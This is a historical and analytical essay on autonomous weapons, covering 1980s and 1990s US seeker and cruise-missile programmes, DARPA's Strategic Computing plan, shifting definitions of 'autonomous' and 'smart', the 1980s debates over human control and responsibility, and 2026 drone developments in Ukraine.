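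Planners would make templates from photographs of the target and its surroundings and load them into the bomb before the mission. The programme's director compared their level of detail to that of stick figures. An inertial unit would take the bomb to the area, where the seeker would switch on, compare its view with the templates and select the point to hit. The goal was to prepare a template within minutes of receiving the photograph and the order to attack. Five free-flight tests were due to start in January 1992.

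If the template shows one particular bridge, the person who supplied the photograph has selected the target and the software only has to find it. But Haystead notes that the bomb could also search for a generic class of target, in which case the software would select the individual target. With the same seeker, a person could therefore select the target on one mission and the software could select it on the next, depending on what the planners had loaded.

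The Air Force was also testing a radar seeker for the Maverick that looked for general properties, such as how strongly an object reflected radar and whether it was moving. Its designers chose these broad criteria to avoid loading a new target description for every mission. The seeker was intended mainly for mobile metal targets such as air defence vehicles, whose positions planners were less likely to know in advance.

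### Thirsty Sabre

DARPA's Thirsty Sabre was the most ambitious project that Haystead described. It was meant to provide the technology for a cruise missile that would search an area of several square kilometres. When the missile identified a target, it would release one of several munitions, then look for another target. It could stay over the area for more than an hour and look at an object from different sides before attacking. An area of 5 square kilometres is nearly 300 times the size of the circle that a SADARM submunition searches.

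Two companies were competing to supply the electronics. Texas Instruments proposed to use an infrared camera to find warm patches and a laser to examine them. From 1.5 kilometres away, the laser lit a spot about half a metre across. It would send about 100 pulses at each patch and measure the distance to each point to map the object's shape. Because a tank might be facing any direction, the computer could then rotate the shape and compare it with stored models.

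A company manager said that the laser improved the false-alarm rate by "orders of magnitude". He was promoting his own product, and Haystead gave no test results to support this. The laser could distinguish a tank from a warm rock by shape, but a full-scale model of a tank would have the same shape.

The missile also needed software to manage the search. The software had to determine where to look next, which sensor to use and whether enough fuel remained, while keeping the missile from stalling. Haystead put the total at hundreds of thousands of lines of code, compared with about 60,000 for the glide bomb. By then, processors the size of a breadbox could run that much code, but they were expensive.

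DARPA planned to carry the sensors on test flights from late 1993 and to fly them on a cruise missile in 1996. Chuck Heber, a deputy director at the agency, said the early data looked good but that DARPA would need much more to make a case for such a weapon. The United States later developed LOCAAS, an experimental loitering munition for attacking tanks, but never deployed it.

### The Navy keeps a person involved

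The Navy considered a different use of the same technology for the land-attack Tomahawk. That missile already compared stored pictures of the ground with images from its camera, but only to correct its course. In the proposed Block IV version, an infrared seeker and recognition software would identify possible targets near the end of the flight, and a data link would send the information to a pilot or perhaps a ship. The operator could then move the aim point or switch the missile to another target.

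In one version of the proposal, a person would choose the target and the missile would fly itself there, which was less work than steering a GBU-15 glide bomb by hand. Gerald Miller, technical director of the Navy's cruise missile office, said the last thing the Navy wanted was for someone to have to fly the missile into the target. He summarised the arrangement as "The man makes the decision, the missile executes it." In another version, the missile would have selected a target of a prescribed kind by itself.

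The proposal had the drawback that *Technology Issues* had identified in all such weapons, since the links of the time reached only slightly beyond the horizon. The Navy was studying relays that could extend the range and resist jamming. The Block IV Tomahawk that eventually entered service has a link that lets operators give it a new target in flight.

This approach was limited by the operator's time as well as by range. An operator can correct the software's mistakes if he sees a clear picture and has time to think, but if he has to approve the software's choices for 50 missiles arriving within a few minutes, he has only a few seconds for each. A navy that adds a link so that humans can select targets therefore also needs enough operators.

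### Recognition in 2026

Recognition software now usually learns from thousands of labelled pictures instead of using templates prepared by engineers. It draws a box around each object and scores it, and designers still have to set a threshold. Training on pictures taken from many angles does much to solve the problem that a tank looks different from each side. The software may still do badly with things missing from its training pictures, such as an unfamiliar vehicle or a tank covered with improvised armour.

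Some seekers already use shape and movement to tell a real target from a decoy. Dougherty (2026), in *Beast in the Machine*, argues that picking a target out from other objects is only a short step further. That is probably right about the software. But a missile that rejects flares is usually chasing an aircraft that a pilot has chosen, so one of the few objects in view is very likely the target. A drone searching a district may have 100 objects in view, none of which is a target.

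One current use in Ukraine closely resembles the LANTIRN cuer. Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, *Found, Hit, Now Without an Operator*, describes software that can detect a target a kilometre away and put a square around it when a person may not yet be able to see it. The software is a cueing aid if the operator has to approve the square, but it has selected the target if the drone attacks whatever is inside.

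Jamming gives both armies in the Ukraine war a reason to let the software continue without an operator. UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) reported in September that AI helped drones and missiles to navigate and recognise targets under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes the two sides as racing towards drones that select and attack targets without a person. A month later, Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

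As jamming becomes less effective, decoys are likely to matter more. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop development"), a 2026 Ukrainian article in LB.ua, discusses whether dummy targets can mislead AI guidance. In 1987, American analysts expected Soviet forces to use the same tactic, and worried about propane heaters that imitated tank engines.

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a Swedish drone had gone further than cueing by choosing and successfully bombing a target, although it relied on a map that a person had drawn. Like the photographs for the 1992 glide bomb, a map can reduce how much the software has to work out.

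In November, two versions of German one-way attack drones passed live-fire trials. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the German procurement office called this a step towards delivering the drones and training troops before the end of the year. Live-fire trials can show that a drone reaches its target and that its warhead works. They show little about whether it would mistake other vehicles for targets unless the testers also put tractors, buses and friendly vehicles on the range.

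Even then, it takes many trials to show that mistakes are rare. A drone that chose correctly only half the time would still have an even chance of passing a single test. To be 95% confident that a drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1% of encounters, testers would need about 300 independent encounters without a mistake. The result would apply only to the kinds of objects, weather and terrain they had used. Combat provides many more encounters, but mistakes by a drone that has lost its radio link may go unseen.

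## What "autonomous" meant in the 1980s

In the 1980s, weapons writers used "autonomous" for at least three different abilities: working without help after launch, finding a target, and making a plan and changing it when circumstances change. A weapon can have one of these abilities without the others, so the same missile could be called autonomous in one publication and human-controlled in another.

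Suppose a tank column turns off a road just after someone launches an attack on it. A Maverick missile keeps following the tank its pilot locked on to, without further input from him. A Skeet dropped over the road searches for a tank by itself but explodes without hitting anything if none is within reach. A machine of the kind DARPA proposed in 1983 might detect that the column had left, estimate its likely position and go there to search.

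### Needing no help after launch

In his 1984 survey, DeMeis treated "autonomous" and "fire-and-forget" as almost the same thing. He wrote that long-range missiles "from ballistic to antiship types" were already autonomous, and that designers could now build autonomous short-range weapons at a reasonable cost.

By this definition, a ballistic missile that only flies to a set of coordinates is autonomous, even though it has no sensor to look for a target and a person has chosen exactly where it should land. DeMeis called Assault Breaker "not entirely fire-and-forget" because a radar aircraft would guide the missile to the target area. The Maverick fits his definition better, although it cannot pick out tanks on its own, as Assault Breaker's submunitions were meant to do.

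One of DeMeis's sources, a programme manager, treated autonomy as a matter of degree. He warned designers to use smaller electronics to make a weapon more independent rather than to improve its performance, which would drive up the cost. This use of the word made sense in an article about keeping crews alive, because a pilot who has turned for home is equally safe whether he or the seeker picked the tank.

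### Finding the target

Three years later, the congressional chapter *Technology Issues* used the word mainly for sensors. It described smart submunitions as having sensors that "autonomously search a target area for a tank", and contrasted them with weapons that kept a "man in the loop", where a person acquires and selects the target and sometimes guides the missile for its whole flight.

The chapter's list of NATO missiles placed the Maverick under "man in the loop", next to the GBU-15 glide bomb and laser-guided bombs. The missile worked as it had in 1984, but it was now an example of human control because a pilot locked it on before launch. A Maverick pilot could leave after firing and most of the other aircrews could not, but a person chose the target for all of these weapons.

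The list did not sort every weapon in this way. It had a separate heading for missiles that rely mainly on inertial guidance, such as the Army's ATACMS and the conventional Tomahawk. These need no help after launch, so they would have been autonomous for DeMeis. Some versions of ATACMS were meant to release submunitions that would choose their own tank targets, but the list classified only the missile's guidance. The Air Force called its bridge-finding bomb project the Autonomous Guided Bomb, while the chapter described the approach as "less than complete autonomy".

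### Planning and adapting

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for a large research programme in machine intelligence, set a much higher standard for autonomy. The agency wrote that the United States might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" instead of "simple guided missiles or remotely piloted vehicles". The autonomous vehicles would carry out complex reconnaissance and attack missions over long distances.

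DARPA complained that existing military computers could not handle unexpected situations. Its example was a radar used in a recent conflict, which it did not name. The radar was supposed to track aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who owned the same model, began sending aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was simple, but the troops could not add it to the radar's software. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write a fix and fly it out, which took several days even as an emergency.

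The plan therefore defined autonomous systems as "true robotic devices" that could sense and interpret their surroundings, plan and reason, start actions, and communicate with people or other machines. A user would set a goal, for example by giving the machine a destination, some limits on the route and a reconnaissance task, and the machine would work out the steps. The plan included communication in its definition, whereas DeMeis saw less dependence on a radio link, which an enemy could attack, as one advantage of an autonomous missile.

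Not all of DARPA's examples of autonomous systems met its own definition. They included cruise missiles and "certain 'smart' munitions", though no cruise missile of 1983 could reason about an unexpected event. The agency noted that some autonomous systems were already in useful service. Only the "completely autonomous" vehicles, and missiles with "more adaptive, predatory forms of terminal homing", needed the new research. DARPA seems to have used "autonomous" alone for what already existed and added "completely" or "truly" for what it wanted to build.

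According to the plan, commanders were particularly worried about what autonomous systems would do in the transition from peace to war, when rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may fire, can change quickly. A unit may be allowed to shoot only in self-defence in the morning and at any enemy vehicle by the afternoon, or a ceasefire may bring the opposite change. A Skeet searches so briefly that the rules are unlikely to change before it fires. A vehicle with the top speed DARPA had in mind, 60 kilometres an hour, would take at least 50 minutes to cover the intended 50 kilometres. New orders sent during that time would help only if the radio link worked and the vehicle could apply the new rule correctly.

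### What the money was for

DARPA expected the first five years to cost about $600 million. It gave yearly figures only for the first three, which came to $295 million. That included $159 million for the underlying technology, such as chips, computer designs and software for vision and speech, and $48 million for the military applications.

In two of the three applications, people would still make the main decisions. The Pilot's Associate was to talk with a fighter pilot, take over routine chores and detect faults early. If the pilot had arranged it beforehand, the system could start some actions on its own, such as adjusting the controls after damage to a wing. A battle management system for a carrier and its escorts was to suggest what the enemy intended, propose responses and simulate their results. It would weigh each response against the rules of engagement and other factors. The commander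 would then choose one. The third application, the autonomous land vehicle, was meant to work without a crew.

The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) supported this choice of projects, although members of the advisory panel disagreed about how useful autonomous vehicles would be in combat. Much of the programme relied on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. The panel said that a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, while a life-or-death military decision might require 10,000 rules and a response within one second. It warned that collecting the rules could cost more than everything else combined, including the hardware, because someone would first have to understand in detail how human experts behave.

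### The autonomous land vehicle

DARPA imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that would plan a route from a digital map, steer around obstacles, identify targets when it arrived and report back. Similar vehicles might carry supplies or deliver weapons. The agency estimated that the vision system alone would need a computer capable of 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million, so they were at least 250 times too slow. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

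*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history originally commissioned by DARPA, describes the programme's demonstration. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, built a fibreglass box on eight wheels, about ten feet high, with a video camera at the front. In May 1985 it drove 1,016 metres along a fairly straight road near Denver in 1,060 seconds, roughly walking pace. It steered by its camera for 870 metres and drove the rest blind, which the rules allowed.

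Finding the road was harder than expected. The vehicle could usually distinguish tarmac from the dirt beside it, but not when other vehicles had tracked dirt on to the tarmac. Shadows, repaired patches and, in autumn, low sun glittering on pebbles in the surface also caused errors. One program for following the road worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. A simpler replacement treated the ground as flat. The next version could handle hills but not curves, and the one after that could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

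The vehicle's best results came in 1987. That summer, with software from Hughes, it drove cross-country on a route it had chosen using map data and its own sensors, avoiding gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes. Roland and Shiman say no autonomous vehicle had done this before. In November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, with a top speed of 20, a third of the speed in DARPA's plan. It also steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 kilometres an hour.

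DARPA dropped the remaining milestones soon afterwards and cancelled the project in April 1988. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. Reviewers thought the contractor had focused too much on passing demonstrations and too little on using new research. The Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and showed little interest, and one officer complained that the project's vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. Carnegie Mellon University continued the research, and one of its later vehicles drove at up to 62 miles an hour on a highway using neural networks, a method the DARPA programme had discounted.

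The cross-country drive was a modest success by DARPA's definition of autonomy, since the vehicle had planned a route and adjusted it to what it encountered. A Skeet could not do this, but it was autonomous in a different way. The sole purpose of its sensor was to identify targets, which the driving demonstrations did not test.

The wider programme cost over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020). Critics called its goals for general machine intelligence unrealistic in 1984, and by 1990 those goals had disappeared. Work on speech recognition and on understanding written language went better and led to military and commercial products.

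### "Smart" and "brilliant"

Writers also tried to rank weapons by intelligence, but the terms they used were no more stable. In October 1983, DARPA used "smart weapons" as another name for precision-guided munitions. It put the term in quotation marks, which suggests that readers already knew it as a nickname. Air & Space Forces Magazine applied "smart" to the laser-guided bombs that American aircraft dropped over North Vietnam in 1972.

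By 1986 the meaning had broadened, and the Office of Technology Assessment remarked that people used "smart weapons" loosely for new sensors and weapons in general. Its own report applied the word to submunitions that search for tanks and mines that detect them by sound. It even applied the word to a proposed bomb fuze that would count the floors of a building before setting off the explosive, though the fuze would have had no part in choosing or finding the building.

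"Brilliant" implied something better than smart. It was in print as part of a weapon's name by February 1992, when Haystead listed the Army's Brilliant Anti-armor submunition, or BAT. The word may have been in use years earlier, since the project dates from 1984. DARPA's *Brilliant Anti-Tank Munition* traces the underlying studies to the early 1970s but does not date the name. SADARM was only "smart," though like BAT it had two kinds of sensor.

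Infoplease's *smart weapon*, an undated reference entry, distinguishes smart weapons, which rely on outside help, from brilliant ones, which guide themselves entirely. It classifies a bomb as smart if its television camera locks on to an image the pilot has identified. Such a bomb can steer itself from then on, so the outside help must be the pilot's identification of the target. A satellite-guided bomb is smart because it needs satellite signals, which have nothing to do with human control. The Skeet would be brilliant by this rule, although the Office of Technology Assessment had called it smart.

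Not everyone kept to the ranking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brilliant Weapons* (1998) used "brilliant" in its headline but was about precision weapons in general. Arnone's definition of "smart", from the same year, excluded laser-guided bombs because a person selects their target, although others had called them smart.

### Haystead's test of independent action

In his 1992 article, Haystead also excluded weapons that need a person during the attack. He found the term "smart weapon" hard to define, and proposed judging weapons by how far they could operate on their own. He accepted that the HARM missile and the Tomahawk were "autonomous after launch", but thought they showed little "true autonomy".

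Haystead judged a weapon by what it could do if the conditions of the attack changed. HARM could do little if its target radar shut down, nor could the Tomahawk if its target moved. He added that neither missile could judge, in the last moments, whether to go through with the attack. He imagined a future weapon whose ability to recognise a white flag might be the only thing that could save its target.

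These are two separate tests, and a weapon may pass one without the other. Tacit Rainbow was designed to keep patrolling if a radar shut down, so it could respond to a change, but it could not decide to spare a working enemy radar. A weapon with a white-flag detector could call off an attack and still be unable to look for another target. The Skeet does poorly on both tests. It holds its fire if it detects nothing suitable, but more because nothing has triggered it than because it has judged whether to attack.

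Haystead did not apply the standard strictly. Later in the article he described the Tomahawk as one of the most truly autonomous systems in the American inventory, presumably by comparison with weapons that a person had to guide. In his account, the engineers whose research led to autonomous weapons had set out to build aids for pilots, some of which grew out of Strategic Computing, and removing the person only later came to look like the next step.

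### Five weapons, three answers

The table applies the three meanings to weapons from earlier sections. For the Maverick and the Skeet, the entries on finding a target follow *Technology Issues*. The other entries are inferred from what is known about how each weapon works.

| Weapon | Needs no help after launch | Finds its own target | Plans and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOW | No | No | No |
| Maverick (television or infrared) | Yes | No, the pilot locks it on | No |
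| Harpoon | Yes | Partly: the crew has a target in mind, but the seeker has to find it | No |
| Skeet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Very little: it can keep searching, but it does not work out a new plan |

Only the TOW is classified the same way under every definition. The Maverick is autonomous if the pilot only has to be free to leave after firing, but not if the weapon must find the tank itself. The Skeet and the Harpy meet both criteria but not DARPA's definition, though DARPA's looser examples might have covered the Skeet as a "smart" munition. The Harpoon is the hardest to classify because the answer depends on how many ships are in the area.

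### How much of the distinction is later

By 1987 at least some people in Washington distinguished fairly clearly between a weapon that steers itself to a target a person has chosen and one that finds its own target. *Technology Issues* based the distinction on who acquired and selected the target, which is close to the test American policy has used since 2012. The Maverick would be classified the same way today.

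But the chapter distinguished guided from autonomous weapons for engineering reasons. A weapon that has to find its own target costs more, is harder to build and is easier to fool, and Congress had to decide which projects to fund. The chapter did not use the distinction to specify which weapons commanders might use or who should approve them. The distinction also had gaps, such as the ATACMS missile, which carries submunitions. Those gaps would matter in a set of rules but did little harm in a survey of guidance technology.

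Officials later reserved "autonomous" for weapons that select and engage targets, called weapons like the Maverick "semi-autonomous", and set different approval procedures for each. A reader who applies those definitions to DeMeis's article will think that in 1984 he was announcing missiles that chose their own targets, when he was mainly describing missiles that let the pilot turn away. Some people already recognized the difference despite the loose vocabulary, including the former Air Force general who blamed lock-on after launch for the Wasp's cost.

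## The 1980s arguments about letting weapons choose targets

Much of the American criticism of weapons that choose their own targets came from people who worked with computers. Many of them joined Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a non-profit in Palo Alto, California. *The Divided Mind* (Beers, 1987), a magazine article about artificial intelligence researchers with doubts about military work, put the local chapter at 280 members. These critics worried most about nuclear war, so they wrote more about missile warning and President Reagan's planned missile shield, nicknamed Star Wars, than about anti-tank munitions. Some of their arguments apply equally well to these munitions, but others are much weaker against a Skeet.

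### Whether software can cope with a battle

A program follows instructions written beforehand, but nobody can list everything that may happen in a battle, and tests reveal little about situations the testers did not think of. Critics concluded that a weapon choosing its own targets would sooner or later meet something its programmers had not foreseen and attack the wrong object. With no person checking the target first, nobody would catch the mistake.

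Three CPSR members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, made this case against DARPA's Strategic Computing programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Beers quotes them as opposing the use of such systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences. That clearly covers launching nuclear missiles. It is less clear that they also had in mind smaller mistakes, such as a Skeet hitting a tractor and possibly killing the driver.

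Jonathan Jacky wrote a chapter on the same programme for *Computers in Battle* (1987), a book that CPSR's executive director, Gary Chapman, edited with David Bellin. Jacky explains in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he meant to argue against developing artificial intelligence for weapons. His chapter reported the criticism of the programme, the Pentagon's replies and what he calls the "wide-eyed claims" people were then making for the technology. David Waltz, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, asked how anyone would know that a robot's software was free enough of errors to let it choose and fire at its own targets.

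Suppose a program must handle only 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether a vehicle's engine is running. These can combine in just over a million ways (2 to the 20th power). Testers who tried one combination a minute, day and night, would need about two years. In practice, engineers can use one test to cover many combinations, because most make no difference to the result. But even testing every combination would not reveal a condition that nobody had listed.

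DARPA's own plan had described a failure of this kind, in which a radar lost track of aircraft that arrived in groups and then split up. DARPA and its critics therefore agreed that existing software was weak. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed programs that could adapt, while the critics doubted that anyone could write such programs or would know if they had succeeded.

In *Can Computers Be Fail-Safe?*, a scornful *PC Magazine* column, Augarten (1986) said that researchers could not yet get a robot to pick out *War and Peace* from a pile of comic books, let alone distinguish friend from foe. He expected an autonomous vehicle to need several million lines of code and the Star Wars missile defense system about 10 million. To show that a tiny error can ruin a program, he said that a full stop typed in place of a comma had doomed a Venus probe in 1962. He probably got the details wrong,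 since NASA blamed a missing hyphen, but that error supports his point equally well.

Augarten conceded that engineers might be able to test an autonomous tank repeatedly under real conditions, whereas Star Wars could not be tested realistically short of a nuclear attack. Parnas, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, also argued that the Star Wars software would not be trustworthy. He had consulted extensively on American defence projects, and in June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising on the system's computing.

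This part of the argument has less force against submunitions, because engineers can test them by dropping as many as they can afford over old tanks. The actual test ranges, however, were much easier environments than Central Europe. A submunition's software also had a narrow task, so its programmers had fewer situations to foresee. The Army sometimes made the task sound much grander. Beers quotes a request for proposals for homing munitions which stated that the weapon would "approach human intelligence in this area" because it would itself decide which target to attack. A sensor that checks for a warm engine is nowhere near human intelligence, and descriptions like this probably helped convince critics that the Army expected too much.

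### People make mistakes too

One reply is that people also attack the wrong targets. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

*Arguments Against*, a page from a Stanford student project of the mid-1990s, says that the Aegis radar system led the ship to shoot down the aircraft. The project's *Conclusion* calls the incident "one example of the failure of an autonomous weapon". But the captain decided to fire, and his missiles homed on echoes of the ship's own radar beam, much as a Sparrow homes on echoes of a fighter's radar. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards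 the ship. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

The system's design may still have contributed. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the crew had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display during a gun battle, with only minutes to decide. Even so, the information was correct, people misread it, and a person chose the target.

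The disaster is good evidence that keeping a person in charge does not prevent terrible mistakes, but it does little to show that software would make fewer. A program told to attack any aircraft that approached the ship and ignored radio warnings would also have fired, because the airliner did both. Settling the question would have required comparing how often people and software chose wrongly under the same conditions, and neither side had such figures for these weapons.

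Gunners and submunitions might not be equally safe even if their error rates were equal. Suppose that 40 gunners each have a 1% chance of choosing the wrong target in a battle, and that their mistakes are unrelated. On average they make 0.4 mistakes per battle, and they make more than three in fewer than one battle in 1,000. Now suppose that 40 submunitions share a software fault, and that conditions in one battle in 100 trigger it and make all 40 attack the wrong objects. The average is still 0.4 mistakes per battle, but the mistakes come 40 at a time.

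Human mistakes can be related too, since one frightened report can mislead a whole crew, as apparently happened on the *Vincennes*. But a crew's confusion usually stays on one ship, while a software fault affects every munition that runs the same software. However, engineers who find the fault can correct it in every weapon, which is much harder to do with a human habit.

The critics also doubted that a person could correct a machine's mistakes in time. *My life as a NATO collaborator* (Borenstein, 1989) describes a 1987 workshop in Bavaria on military computers. Borenstein, a pacifist and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, attended to discuss help systems, which advise users on what to do next. He imagined an operator in a battle who asks the computer for help, and the computer advises pressing the red button. With seconds to decide, the operator probably presses it. Borenstein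 argued that if people always do as the computer advises, they close the loop "almost as effectively as if humans weren't involved".

Borenstein had command systems in mind, including nuclear ones, but his objection also applies to a pilot who fires at whatever the recognition software has marked. He thought expert systems would make matters worse, because they apply rules without understanding the subject and can miss even grotesque errors. The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake when they believed one another instead of the computer, which had the correct altitude. In both cases someone had to judge the machine's output with very little time, and neither case shows that people should generally trust the machine more or less.

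People do catch errors when they have time and other evidence to check. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command falsely showed a missile attack on the United States after someone had loaded a war-game tape. Fighters took off, and the staff called off the alert after six minutes. According to Borenstein's article, one more minute would have brought in the president. A Skeet searches for much less than six minutes and sends no report to anyone.

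### Who answers for the weapon

In *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility*, an editorial in the computer magazine *Byte*, Lemmons (1985) considered who would take the blame when a weapon went wrong. He described a school whose new computer scheduled some pupils' lunch hour for 8:30 in the morning. People blamed the computer, but someone had forgotten to specify that lunch should be in the middle of the day.

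Lemmons thought the phrase "autonomous weapons" encouraged people to make the same excuse for much worse mistakes. He argued that computers do what people tell them to do, even when people fail to foresee the results. A man who digs a pit and lines it with sharpened stakes is responsible for killing whoever falls in. A terrorist who plants a time bomb murders its victims, even if he meant to kill someone else. An unmanned tank that detects and destroys certain objects also does only what people arranged in advance. Lemmons therefore called such weapons "glorified booby traps" and wanted the individuals who decide to deploy them to "bear responsibility for everything these weapons do".

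This rule has the advantage that somebody is always answerable. If a contractor's programming error made a submunition attack a tractor and kill the farmer, the commander who released it would have to answer for the death even if he knew nothing of the error. That gives him a strong reason to demand thorough tests and to keep the weapon away from farms. But if answering for the death means punishment, the rule is harsh, because he did not intend the death and could not have foreseen it. Lemmons's examples do not cover accidents, since the man with the pit and the terrorist both set out to kill. Lemmons did not say whether a deployer should explain and make amends for an accident or go to prison for it.

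The comparison with a booby trap suggests that autonomous weapons need not be a special category, which is largely right as far as responsibility goes. A pit trap doesn't require a new theory of responsibility, and a sensor and a computer do not by themselves create a need for one.

If an autonomous weapon is a kind of booby trap, it is reasonable to want special rules for how armies use it, because governments already had such rules for mines and booby traps. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines required a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it. A United Nations protocol of 1980 banned booby traps attached to toys, food or medical supplies. It also let forces scatter mines from aircraft or guns only in areas that were military objectives or contained them, and only if the forces recorded the location or the mines had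 some means of becoming harmless. These rules limit the places, times and triggers of weapons that go off when nobody is there to see the victim.

Lemmons's examples also leave out a difference in how weapons and their victims meet. Someone who digs a pit has at least seen the ground where it will stay, while a Harpy can fly for hundreds of kilometres over ground its crew has never seen. A pit is indiscriminate but predictable, because it catches anyone heavy enough to fall through the cover. Recognition software may reject nearly everything it detects, but its users may struggle to predict which few objects it will attack. A time bomb does not look for a target, because the bomber has already chosen the place and the hour.

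Lemmons considered a pit "just as autonomous a weapon as an unmanned tank". That is true if "autonomous" means working without help after someone has set the weapon, as DeMeis had used the word a few months earlier, but not if an autonomous weapon must also go and find its target. The ERAM mine comes closest to fitting the comparison, since it waited beside a road like a trap and then fired a Skeet that searched for the tank.

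The people who built the weapons also had to decide how much responsibility they bore. Beers interviewed a 26-year-old engineer whose company had won a $1.5 million share of the Army's computerised battle management system. The engineer and fifteen colleagues asked the managers to tell all employees before bidding for Pentagon work, and to make anyone considering a military project hear colleagues' arguments first. *Computing, research, and war*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, similarly asked computer scientists to examine openly what their work was for, and complained that computer science courses rarely encouraged this. It did not ask them to break with the military, although it considered some justified in refusing military money.

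At the workshop in Bavaria, Borenstein was surprised that the military officers took the dangers more seriously than some of the civilians did. He asked a civilian contractor whether an artificial intelligence help system was more likely than an ordinary one to produce a catastrophe. The contractor said it probably was, "if you were interested in that sort of question". When another civilian dismissed a danger as too improbable to discuss, the officers sided with Borenstein because the consequences of a mistake would be so grave.

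### Whether armies needed such weapons

Supporters replied that an army without these weapons would lose more soldiers. General William Westmoreland, then the US Army's chief of staff, said in 1969 that Americans expected technology to "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Chapman quoted him in CPSR's newsletter in the fall of 1987. *Arguments For*, the student project's page on the supporters' case, relies heavily on Chapman's article for both sides.

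The United States also had fewer young men to recruit. *Arguments For* puts the number of men aged 15 to 19 at about 10.7 million in 1980 and 8.6 million later, a fall of 20%. Machines could also work in places contaminated by nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, where soldiers could not survive for long. Beers found that the Army's Quartermaster School had requested a robot to cross such a battlefield and decontaminate and bury the dead.

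Chapman replied that soldiers would find themselves "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems". If fog blinds the sensors, an infantry unit that relies on submunitions to stop tanks may be worse off than one with more guns. According to *Arguments For*, supporters also pointed to the political fallout from American deaths in questionable conflicts. But if casualties make such conflicts unpopular, weapons that reduce casualties may make the conflicts easier to start.

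Much of the saving in lives also came from fire-and-forget guidance, which did not require the weapon to choose its target. A weapon that chose its own target spared a pilot from getting close enough to see the tank, which helped most deep behind the front, among heavy air defences. It helped less for a soldier who could fire a missile such as the Javelin from behind cover.

The supporters' argument about numbers had a similar gap. *Arguments For* puts the Soviet advantage in conventional weapons at two or three to one and the Soviet lag in computing at five to seven years. NATO had good reason to use its lead in computers to make each weapon more effective, but laser-guided bombs also did that. To justify letting weapons choose targets, supporters also had to show that no person could choose them in time. They had a good case for a tank column 100 kilometres away, where an enemy could jam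 the radio link and an operator could attend to only one tank at a time, but a weaker one nearer the front.

Estimates of Pentagon spending on autonomous weapons depended on what counted as autonomous. The project's *Conclusion* cites Chapman's figure of more than $300 million a year. Beers reports only about $170 million for all military artificial intelligence in 1987, so Chapman was presumably also counting weapons with simpler electronics.

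### The nuclear threshold

The most ambitious claim for the new weapons was that they would make nuclear war less likely. *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), a report by a commission advising the US government on long-term strategy, warned that nuclear threats could fail in a crisis because the public would not support them. The commission wanted the United States and its allies to use new technologies of "precision, control, and intelligence" to destroy military targets more selectively, which does not require the weapon to choose the target.

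European governments had relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense* recounts that the alliance decided in 1967 to try first to stop an attack by conventional means, but its members never paid for enough divisions, aircraft and supplies to do so. General Rogers's plan to attack the Warsaw Pact's later waves would have required military spending to rise by 4% a year, or nearly half over ten years, which few European parliaments were likely to approve. The Heritage Foundation's *The Conventional Arms Balance, Part 3* notes that governments had not honoured an earlier pledge to strengthen their conventional defences. By about 1987 no European government had shown official interest in either the radar aircraft or the ATACMS missile, which the United States considered essential to the plan.

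Many Europeans also disliked the aim of enabling NATO to fight for longer without nuclear weapons, because West Germany in particular might then suffer a long and devastating conventional war. Some officials thought that the threat of early nuclear use was what deterred the Soviet Union from attacking, and that a stronger conventional defence would suggest that the United States was less willing to carry out that threat.

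Other critics feared that the weapons would cause the escalation they were supposed to prevent. Several of the proposed missiles could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. A Soviet officer who saw one on radar, heading for the rear, would have only minutes to act and no way of telling which kind it carried, so he might assume it was nuclear. Supporters could answer that the Soviet Union already lived with this uncertainty, because NATO's aircraft and heavy guns had been able to deliver both kinds of weapon for decades. That answer is fair for a short-range shell, but less reassuring for a missile aimed at a headquarters or an airfield. The danger comes from the missile and its range, so it would be the same if the missile carried unguided bomblets. A Skeet dropped from an aircraft near the front would hardly add to it.

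In *The Automated Battlefield* (1986), the British physicist Frank Barnaby, a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that accurate missiles and better sensors had given the defender the advantage, because a cheap missile could destroy an expensive tank, aircraft or ship. He thought Western Europe could therefore rely on short-range weapons that were good at stopping an invasion but of little use for starting one. This defence would threaten the Soviet Union less than long-range missiles would, and it would let NATO depend less on nuclear weapons.

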